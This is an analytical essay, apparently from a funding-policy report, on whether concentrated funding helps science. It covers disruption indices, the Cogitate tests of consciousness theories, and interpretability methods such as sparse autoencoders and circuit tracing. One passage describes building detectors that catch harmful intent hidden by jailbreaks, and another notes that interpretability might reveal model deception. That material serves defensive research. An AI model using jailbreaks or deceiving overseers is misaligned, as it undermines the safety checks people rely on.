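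Other researchers now dispute the effect itself. Petersen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger teams scored slightly higher on the disruption index after adjusting for the length of reference lists and the number of citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but attributed it to counting citations for only five years, since papers by small teams tend to attract attention later. Small teams scored higher again when citations were counted for ten years or more, and the same reversal occurred within a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005.

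Huang and Xie made a more basic objection in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026). Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list automatically lowers the index. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper that has five references. If 30 of them also cite at least one of those references, and 200 other papers cite only the references, D is (70 − 30)/300, or about 0.13. If the new paper had listed 50 references instead, perhaps 70 of the 100 papers would also cite at least one of them, and 2,000 others would cite only the references. D would then be (30 − 70)/2,100, or about −0.02, even though later scientists had used the new paper in the same way.

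To remove this bias, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher, whether the count covered two years of citations, thirty years or all citations. This conflicts with the finding of Lin and colleagues, who also corrected for the length of reference lists but used a statistical adjustment. The result seems to depend on how analysts correct for length.

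Huang and Xie then designed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across about 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning work. In each of six collections, a recognised paper ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% under the old index.

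The new index also rewards popularity. Suppose 200 papers cite a reference. If 1,000 papers cite the new work and a tenth of them also cite the reference, the score is (900 − 100)/1,100, or 0.73. If only 50 papers cite the new work, with the same one-tenth overlap, the score is (45 − 5)/245, or 0.16. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams usually have many citations, so popularity may account for some of the index's agreement with the experts.

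All of these studies are correlational, and Huang and Xie warn against interpreting their result as the effect of adding an author. Larger teams may have better equipment or choose different subjects. The literature on disruption is not yet a good reason to break up a large programme or to start one.

### Bigger grants, longer grants and changes of subject

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared funding with output over four years for university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. It measured output by researchers' number of papers, total citations, citations to their most-cited paper, and number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money produced more, but the relationship was weak, and the extra output per dollar generally declined as grants grew. Researchers whose funding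 increased did not reliably improve.

This is also a correlation, but it is more persuasive because committees tend to give larger grants to scientists who are already successful, which should make large grants look better than they are. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed the wider literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020) and found that studies mostly pointed to constant or diminishing returns as grants get larger. But these studies largely compare ordinary grants of different sizes, so they can't rule out a threshold below which a grant is useless, such as the price of a brain scanner that a laboratory needs.

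How long the money lasts may matter more. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The institute supports people instead of projects, in renewable five-year terms, and tolerates early failure. The prize winners typically relied on NIH grants, which are shorter and tied to particular projects. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the economists estimated that the institute's support increased total publications by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% for citations by 96%.

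The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. We would expect more successes and more failures if the funding encouraged scientists to take risks. But the institute did not choose its scientists at random, and may have been good at spotting people who were about to do outstanding work. Its scientists also received prestige and generous budgets, so the study can't isolate the effect of longer terms. Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about AI Forge's twelve-month projects, at least for basic research.

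A government that wants a new field to grow also has to persuade scientists to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding. He compared scientists' earlier work with the topics of targeted NIH calls for proposals and looked at who applied. His estimates come from scientists' choices about real funding opportunities, so they are more informative about redirection than a comparison of large and small teams, though they depend on a statistical model of those choices.

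Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive, possibly enough to outweigh the extra cost. For consciousness science, his results suggest starting with people who already study attention, sleep or anaesthesia, since they would have to change their research less than a biochemist would. It might also be cheaper to train new researchers than to persuade established ones to change subjects.

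### More ideas than scientists can test

Most of this evidence dates from before AI made it quicker to think of hypotheses, write code and read the literature. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and fewer said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

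Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% use more than a quarter of the saved time to check its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters of checking.

Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have overrepresented heavy users of AI. The scientists also gave only impressions, because nobody counted the hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the team had not examined the quality of the ideas, though he suspected many were worth considering.

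In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics on a special ChatGPT plan, 98% of survey respondents nevertheless expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. People who signed up for such a plan are likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Even if they are right, the backlog could still grow, because new ideas may arrive faster than the field can work through them.

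Consciousness science already had many untested theories before AI arrived. A language model can now draft another in minutes, but the experiments to test it still take months. If AI keeps making theories easier to produce, research programmes will gain more from funding tests and less from funding new theories.

Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can do nearly everything on a computer. An AI agent can propose an explanation of a network, alter the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Codreanu expects fields like this to gain most from AI, but they still need computing power and good benchmarks. A public programme might therefore achieve more by paying for computing power and benchmarks than by hiring people to run experiments that agents could soon run. It might also reserve some money for unusual ideas, since about half the scientists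 in the survey said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

### When concentration has worked

Large programmes have done best when they produced something that scientists could check along the way and use before the programme ended. The genome sequence and the brain atlases from Europe and the United States met this condition, unlike a detailed simulation of the human brain. The genome project also tested its methods on small organisms first. Outsiders mattered in both of the older programmes. Celera pushed the public genome project to go faster, and the signatories of the 2014 letter forced the Human Brain Project to correct its course.

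Three programmes are too few to establish a rule, and a success can easily look well planned in hindsight. The pattern is still worth considering when deciding what to fund next.

Consciousness science doesn't meet these conditions on its main question, but parts of the field do. For example, twenty hospitals could measure brain complexity in 1,000 unresponsive patients with the same equipment and protocol, publish the data as they went, and follow the patients for two years to see who recovered. Anyone could check whether they had done it, and the results would help doctors even if every current theory turned out to be wrong.

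Interpretability meets more of the conditions, since researchers have test networks to practise on and can share their tools immediately. Watney's plan to chart the inside of advanced AI systems is less promising. Even if researchers agreed on how to divide a network into parts, their map would soon be out of date, because companies replace their leading AI models within months. The human genome barely changed between 1990 and 2003, while it was being mapped. If mapping an AI model also took thirteen years, hardly anyone would still be using that model by the end, so a programme would do better to aim for methods that also work on later models.

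## What coordinated tests of consciousness theories have shown

Templeton World Charity Foundation has already funded a concentrated programme of consciousness research, made up of several adversarial collaborations. The first of these teams published its study, Cogitate, in 2025. It had more money, participants and coordination than most experiments in the field. If theories survive mainly because nobody pays to test them, as Hoel argues, Cogitate should have made at least one theory much harder to defend.

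### An attempt to reduce the number of theories

The foundation launched the programme in October 2019. Science's *Outlandish competition seeks the brain’s source of consciousness* (2019) put its size at $20 million. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* says the programme aimed to make progress by "reducing the number of theories". Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, said of the theories in Science, "Like vampires, they're very difficult to slay." Dawid Potgieter, who coordinated the programme, hoped to narrow them down but told Quanta Magazine (*Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas*, 2019) that he did not expect to arrive at a single theory that explained everything.

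The programme was also meant to change scientists' incentives. Templeton World Charity Foundation (2020) pointed out that many scientists need positive results to keep their funding, which gives them little reason to look for evidence against their own theories. The foundation offered $5 million for a test of global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory, on condition that leading supporters of both agreed on the experiments beforehand.

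Each collaboration began with a workshop. Templeton World Charity Foundation lists six workshops between 2018 and 2021, and five produced at least one usable experiment. The exception was a meeting at the University of Arizona in January 2020, where 23 people compared integrated information theory with orchestrated objective reduction, the theory that consciousness comes from quantum processes inside neurons. The leading advocates of both theories attended and had a funder ready to pay, but they could not find an experiment suitable for a joint test, a problem that more money would not have solved.

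### How Cogitate worked

The Cogitate team recruited 256 people and recorded their brain activity while they looked at pictures. It used three methods because each has a different weakness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used on 120 people, tracks changes in blood flow. It locates activity fairly precisely but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used on another 102, detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Its timing is excellent, but signals from one area can appear to come from another. The other 34 were epilepsy patients whose surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains. Electrodes give good timing and location, but only for the areas where they are placed.

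The pictures showed faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes that resembled letters. There were 20 examples of each, seen from the front, the left or the right, and each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to press a button when they saw particular targets, such as one face and one object. The letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to that task, so the researchers could study brain activity when people see something without having to respond to it. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

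Supporters of the two theories helped choose the predictions and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Researchers who favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined their methods on a third of the usable recordings and ran the final tests on the rest, which made it harder to choose an analysis because they liked its result.

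### What passed and what failed

The predictions concerned where and for how long the brain holds information about a picture, and which brain areas work together. Ferrante and colleagues report mixed results for both theories.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information? | At the back of the cortex. Passed. | The prefrontal cortex should hold it too. It held the type of picture, but little or nothing about which way a face was turned. |
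| How long does it last? | As long as the picture. Passed by the agreed rule, but information about orientation faded early. | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. Failed. | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly. Failed on the agreed measure, but found on a measure added later. |

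To find out where the brain held information about an image, the researchers trained software to tell from the recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With recordings from the back of the cortex, the software was more than 95% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With recordings from the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy reached about 70%, and only for a fraction of a second. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that adding the prefrontal recordings to those from the back would not improve accuracy, and it did not. This result also fits workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information but does not add any.

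Orientation was a harder test for workspace theory. Faces were turned to the front, left or right, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The software could identify a face's orientation from the back of the cortex with all three methods. From the prefrontal cortex, it was correct 35% of the time with MEG, which may have picked up signals from further back, and did no better than chance with electrodes. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences, this information should have been there, because participants presumably saw which way the faces were turned.

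The most serious result for workspace theory was the lack of a second burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared. The viewer's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace should update, and Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, had predicted a new ignition. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of one response when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The method could detect this pattern, because the pattern appeared at ten electrodes in visual areas.

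Integrated information theory fared worst on its prediction about synchrony. Its supporters reasoned that if a face and its details form one experience, the brain areas that represent them should stay synchronised while the face is visible. Ferrante and colleagues found that the areas were synchronised for less than 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than predicted. Support was also thin for the theory's prediction that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did, which was true at only 25 of 657 electrodes there.

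### How each side explained its failures

In the study's supplement, Melanie Boly, Koch and Giulio Tononi concluded that the results supported integrated information theory overall. They thought its prediction about synchrony might have failed because the study had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the team had relaxed its planned rule for choosing electrodes. But Ferrante and colleagues reported similar results when they restricted the analysis to electrodes that responded to the pictures, so the relaxed rule may matter less than the shortage of electrodes.

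Boly, Koch and Tononi also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. This suggestion is less convincing, because the low-frequency synchrony was brief too, and most of it was the brain's immediate response to the picture.

Dehaene emphasised that the prefrontal cortex had ignited when pictures appeared, even irrelevant ones, as his theory predicts. He thought people might have stopped attending to a picture before it vanished. If so, they would not have consciously noticed it vanish, and he would expect no second burst. He thought they might also not have consciously noticed a picture's orientation, which never mattered to the task. He also argued that prefrontal neurons with different roles lie so close together that an electrode, which averages over tens of thousands of them, could miss the information (Ferrante and colleagues).

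Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture stayed on the screen. If Dehaene is right about attention and the experience ended sooner, some of that activity was unconscious, and the recordings would be evidence against his rivals. The experiment could not show which interpretation was right because it did not compare pictures that people saw with pictures they missed. The researchers assumed that people experienced each picture for as long as it was shown. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, both members of the Cogitate team, have since questioned a similar assumption, that waking experience is a continuous stream, in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). They think this assumption is partly why consciousness science has reached an impasse.

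Dehaene's explanation is easy to test, and he proposed ways to do it. Experimenters could make the object's disappearance more interesting, such as by having it slide behind a screen, or ask participants how long they stayed aware of the picture. If the second burst still failed to appear, his explanation would no longer work. In his February 2026 lecture, *Distilling the neural correlates of conscious perception*, Dehaene still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory. This is reasonable for the first burst, which Cogitate found, but not yet for the second.

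### The second experiment and the other collaborations

Cogitate's second experiment addresses Dehaene's complaint about the missing comparison. According to Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, people play an absorbing video game while pictures appear in the background. Players sometimes miss a picture even though it is clearly visible. Researchers can compare the brain's responses to noticed and missed pictures without having to show the missed ones more faintly or briefly.

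Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues presented findings from this video-game method at a conference in May 2026, under the title *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*. As the title indicates, they identified two stages. Finding two stages would not settle the dispute by itself, because supporters of one theory could equate the experience with the earlier stage and supporters of another with the later one.

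Another team plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Unlike Cogitate, animal studies can change activity in a brain area to find out whether an experience depends on it. The team first met to plan this work at a workshop in October 2019 and published its methods more than six years later, in February 2026 (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

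Other teams are comparing different theories. The University of Amsterdam's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022) describes a three-year, $3.6 million project whose three experiments compare integrated information theory with active inference and neurorepresentationalism. In the latter two theories, the brain constructs experience from its best guesses about the world. In November 2020 the foundation funded a test of higher-order theories against first-order theories, in which a perception can be conscious without any further representation of it. It also awarded $139,692 for *Study of the Formation, Practice, and Effect of Adversarial Collaboration*, a project on how such teams form and work.

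The Cogitate team has also released its recordings, including the data described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so supporters of other theories can check their predictions without paying for a new study. The recordings are useful for this even if neither of the theories Cogitate tested is right.

### Why failed predictions did not remove a theory

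Cogitate's results challenged important predictions of both theories but ruled out neither theory. Rony Hirschhorn, one of the researchers, told Middlebrooks (2025) that both theories "have some homework to do". Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

This is partly because nobody can derive a prediction about what electrodes will record from the core of either theory alone. The core of integrated information theory, for instance, does not mention the back of the cortex. Tononi and his colleagues conjectured that this region was a good candidate for the physical basis of consciousness because its dense, grid-like connections should produce a lot of integration. To predict sustained synchrony, they also had to assume that such connections produce synchrony at particular frequencies and that the electrodes could detect it. If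 the synchrony is absent, at least one of these claims is false, but the experiment does not show which.

How much a failed prediction should count against a theory therefore depends on how much people trust these extra assumptions. Suppose someone gives the core of a theory a 50% chance of being true and thinks there is a 70% chance that all the extra assumptions hold. If the core and the assumptions are all true, the predicted signal is certain to appear. Otherwise it has a 20% chance of appearing for some other reason. When the signal does not appear, the probability that the core is true becomes

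(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

The theory's probability has fallen by more than half. But someone who gives the assumptions a 30% chance of being true should lower the theory's probability only to 41%. These invented numbers show how two reasonable people can agree on the result but disagree about how much it counts against the theory.

The Cogitate team adopted the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists may repair a theory after a failed prediction, but that a theory which needs repeated repairs is degenerating (Ferrante and colleagues). On this view, a single experiment should rarely be enough to reject a theory, so it is not surprising that Cogitate's was not. Several more failed predictions would be much more damaging.

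Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on an October 2026 paper in the journal *Neuron* by two senior consciousness researchers, Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale. They complain that supporters of grand theories can fit almost any result to their theories, for instance by treating negative findings as "implementation problems". Tononi's and Dehaene's responses to Cogitate partly fit this description. But both also named experiments that could show their explanations to be wrong, which people who only want to protect a theory tend to avoid doing.

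It is also hard to tell which theories a result supports or undermines. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, points out that some higher-order theorists also expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the content of visual experience, so the missing information about orientation is a problem for them as well. Supporters of several theories expected to find information at the back of the cortex, so finding it there does little to favour integrated information theory over the others.

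The theories may address different questions. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, integrated information theory is meant to explain why any physical system has experiences at all, while workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report. If so, evidence that the brain broadcasts information could support workspace theory without counting much against integrated information theory.

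### The pseudoscience letter

The Cogitate team announced its first results in June 2023. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) noted that scientists still took more than 20 theories seriously. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls this period a low point in a sometimes acrimonious debate.

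The signatories objected to news reports that presented integrated information theory as a leading theory that had passed an experimental test. They said the experiments had tested only predictions that some theorists had made about the brain, and that these predictions did not follow from the theory's core. They also disliked the theory's implications, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, and worried that people might use the theory in decisions about coma patients or abortion.

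Other researchers, including some who thought the theory was wrong, defended its scientific standing. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was on the Cogitate team, thought the theory had many problems but that "pseudoscience" was far too strong. In a 2025 reply in Nature Neuroscience, Tononi and his colleagues described the quarrel as a clash between two paradigms. They start from the properties of experience and ask what a physical system needs to have them, while their critics usually start from what the brain does.

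The signatories were right about the gap between the core of integrated information theory and the predictions tested, as the Cogitate team had acknowledged. But workspace theory has a similar gap. Its core is a claim about broadcasting, so Dehaene could place the workspace in other brain areas if the prefrontal cortex turned out not to matter. Calling only integrated information theory pseudoscience therefore requires another reason, such as its strange implications, but those don't make it untestable.

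Some signatories also had their own theories to promote. Hakwan Lau, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming all support higher-order theories. All three took part in the foundation's workshops, and Lau attended the 2018 meeting that led to Cogitate (Templeton World Charity Foundation). So even people who had helped to plan the programme did not accept that its first experiment tested the theory. An advance agreement commits only the people who make it, so other researchers may still reject the test.

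### Two robots with the same answers

Hoel's cheaper way to reduce the number of theories is to look for logical problems in them. He and Johannes Kleiner set out the substitution argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). It begins with how scientists test a theory. They infer what someone is experiencing from what the person says or does, and they use the theory to predict the experience from measurements of what is happening inside the person. If the inference and the prediction disagree, the theory has failed.

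In a thought experiment, two robots watch a lamp flash three times, each time either red or green. Each robot then reports whether the number of red flashes was odd. Robot A has circuits that feed back into each other, and it updates its answer after every flash. Robot B has no feedback. It records the three colours and looks up the answer in a fixed table with eight entries, one for each possible sequence. The two robots give the same answer for every sequence.

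According to integrated information theory, Robot B is not conscious because a system without feedback has no integration, while Robot A may be slightly conscious. But the robots give identical reports, so scientists who rely on reports have to draw the same conclusion about both. Nobody has to build the robots to see that the theory will fail, because it is wrong about Robot B if the scientists conclude that both are conscious and wrong about Robot A if they conclude that neither is.

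A theorist could avoid this by making consciousness depend only on a system's inputs and outputs. The theory would then make the same prediction about both robots, but no experiment could refute it, because its predictions would always match whatever scientists inferred from behaviour. If a theory instead depends on a system's internal workings, a substitution seems to refute it in advance. *Falsification and consciousness* applies this objection to most contemporary theories and suggests that workspace theory may instead be unfalsifiable. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel extends the argument to theories on which consciousness depends on the program a system runs, since different programs can produce the same outputs.

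Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that the argument does not apply to a broad class of functionalist theories, which define consciousness by what a system does. He offers a proof that no substitutions exist for these theories, which protects them from being refuted in advance. But a functionalist theory that depends only on inputs and outputs still faces the other half of the dilemma.

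Supporters of integrated information theory can instead reject the starting point by arguing that reports are good evidence of experience in humans, whose brains are similar, but not in a robot that works from a lookup table. They would test the theory on people first, then use it to judge whether the robots are conscious. This is a reasonable approach in much of science, but a workspace theorist could do the same and reach a different verdict, and the robots' answers could not show who was right.

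A more practical reply is that nobody could build a table that substitutes for a human brain. A table covering 30 flashes would need more than a billion entries, and one for ordinary conversation would not fit in the universe. But language models already produce reports much like a person's, with very different internal workings, so scientists face a version of the problem even if nobody can build the table.

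Hoel argues that a system that keeps learning changes how it responds to inputs, so a fixed substitute would soon give different answers. He concludes that theories based on continual learning can be both testable and non-trivial, and that today's language models are not conscious because they do not learn in this way. A critic could ask whether a larger lookup table, with an entry for every possible history of inputs, would also imitate a system that learns.

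The substitution argument costs almost nothing and could rule out many theories at once, but only for people who accept that identical reports justify identical conclusions, which Tononi's side does not. The disagreement then becomes about what counts as evidence rather than which brain areas matter, and another brain scan is unlikely to resolve it.

### What ten times the money could have done

With $50 million instead of $5 million, the Cogitate team could have tested each side's explanations for its failed predictions much sooner. The project took seven years from the first workshop to publication. With more staff and laboratories, the team could have run the video-game experiment, the animal studies and Dehaene's suggested tests at the same time. If the second burst and the sustained synchrony had still been missing, both theories would now need several revisions, and their supporters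 would have fewer ways to explain the failures.

More money would have done less to increase the number of human recordings. The team had hoped to recruit 50 patients with electrodes but recruited 34, mainly because of the pandemic. Those patients had 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, so getting 120 at the same rate would take about 340 patients. Researchers can't choose the locations, because surgeons place electrodes where treatment requires them. Better devices could help more than a larger sample. Stockart and colleagues (2026) review recordings from single neurons, which could show whether the prefrontal cortex holds details that larger electrodes miss, and discuss new technologies that may overcome current limits.

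A larger budget might therefore have led scientists to abandon a claim about the brain, such as that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts every detail of an experience. It would have been less likely to lead them to abandon the core of either theory, because supporters could still change the assumptions that connect it to the brain. Some of the money might have been better spent on paying a few theorists to strengthen those connections, and to state in advance which ones they would give up, than on more scanning.

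Owen and Goodale would spend the $50 million on practical questions instead. Twenty years ago, Owen's team asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded like a healthy volunteer's. Some later patients used the same method to answer yes or no. Highfield reports that Owen and Goodale credit this to careful experiments rather than any grand theory. The method works because a patient who can follow instructions gives scientists something close to a report. It would not work for the two robots, which could follow the instructions equally well, and spending $50 million would not have established whether either was conscious.

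## Whether interpretability research is ready to be scaled up

Interpretability researchers can rerun an experiment on the same model as often as they like, without waiting for patients or surgeons. Whether a large budget would help depends on what is holding them back. In its guide to AI Forge, DARPA writes that "interpretability methods do not currently scale", which suggests a need for computing power and automation. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 response to a foundation's call for proposals, instead argues that researchers had little worth scaling because they almost never understood any part of a network well. If that is still true, a large programme would mostly apply inadequate methods to bigger models.

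### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Researchers have already worked hard to make sparse autoencoders larger and better, so the results are a good test of what scaling achieves. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, converts a model's activations into a list of strengths, one for each component and most of them zero. Each component has a direction, which is a fixed list of as many numbers as there are activations. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its component's strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the strengths.

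Researchers hope that describing activations in terms of human concepts will incur the smallest penalty, and in many cases it seems to. But the description with the smallest penalty can also mislead, as in a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "US state" and "Texas" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever a text mentions Texas. Using a separate component for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single component that points halfway between them, with a strength of √2, reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged component, and the "US state" component stays inactive on texts about Texas, so anyone who used it to find mentions of states would miss Texas.

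Changes to the design can reduce such problems. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues improved on the standard trade-off between reconstructing activations accurately and using few active components in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It is harder to tell whether a better trade-off means a better explanation.

### How circuit tracing works

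An autoencoder lists what may be present in the activations at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how one component leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues needed both kinds of information to study Dallas and Austin, so they used a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the model's multi-layer perceptrons add to the activations. Each component reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

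Σ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

The first sum runs over the layers, where y is the perceptron's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's version of it. The second runs over the components, where a is a component's strength, w is the size of its contribution to the outputs, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so the penalty hardly increases when an already strong component becomes stronger.

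The team can then run the model with the transcoder in place of the perceptrons. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, after the team excluded the easiest ones. This share rose as the team added components, so the method improves with size in this respect.

To study a single prompt, the team corrects the transcoder's mistakes with error terms that nobody can interpret, and copies the attention patterns from the original model. The influence of one component on another is then a product:

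influence = strength of the first component × weight of the connection

For example, if a "Texas" component has a strength of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" component has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that component's input. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the components and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group the remaining components by hand, form a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

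In one success, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it starts a line, rather than only when it reaches the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model produced a second line ending in "rabbit". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. When the team suppressed them there and switched on a component for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

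Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the method does not show why attention moves information from one token to another. They describe the field as "still in search of the right abstractions". Explaining a quarter of prompts is useful for discovering how models can work, but much less useful for safety checks, because a dangerous fault could be in the other three-quarters.

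### When a simple probe did better

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts even when a jailbreak disguises it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

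A linear probe, which uses all the activations, was better at identifying harmful prompts of unfamiliar kinds than detectors built from a few autoencoder components. The probe scored 0.999 on these prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with only one component could not fit even the training prompts, and one with about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected autoencoders to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe might learn accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas a detector built from a few meaningful components should be more likely to pick up harmful intent itself.

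The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced the gap only to 0.039.

The autoencoder helped the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best components for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods could find similar flaws.

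One failed application would not be a good reason to abandon autoencoders. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, and a linear probe could then capture the mixture even if the autoencoder had separated the concepts correctly. Smith and colleagues were more worried that other groups had also reported poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

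In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right components. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct answer. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The Texas example shows how this can happen, because a merged component can reconstruct activations perfectly without matching either of the original concepts. A funder who rewarded better reconstruction could therefore pay for years of work that improved reconstruction without finding more of the true features.

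The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that the strength of that direction shows how much of the concept is present, may also be unreliable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they do not show how common the problem is. He accepts that steering and linear probes often work well. But researchers cannot assume that a direction means the same thing at every strength.

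### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that trying to reverse-engineer neural networks is a mistake. They compare a network to the weather. Meteorologists can predict more by studying large patterns than by following every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the same to be true of AI models, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions.

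They also point out that the parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description were enough, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short summary might describe a model's usual behaviour but would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

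Their other evidence is the field's record. Saliency maps, for instance, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, the parts of the model it had identified performed less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

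They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison.

The argument from size is persuasive only against explaining a model completely. Researchers learned that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin without compressing the whole model into a paragraph. One well-supported example would also be enough to show that a model sometimes deceives people, but partial explanations cannot show that it never does, because the deception might depend on something nobody has explained. Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is therefore strongest against using interpretability to certify that a model is safe.

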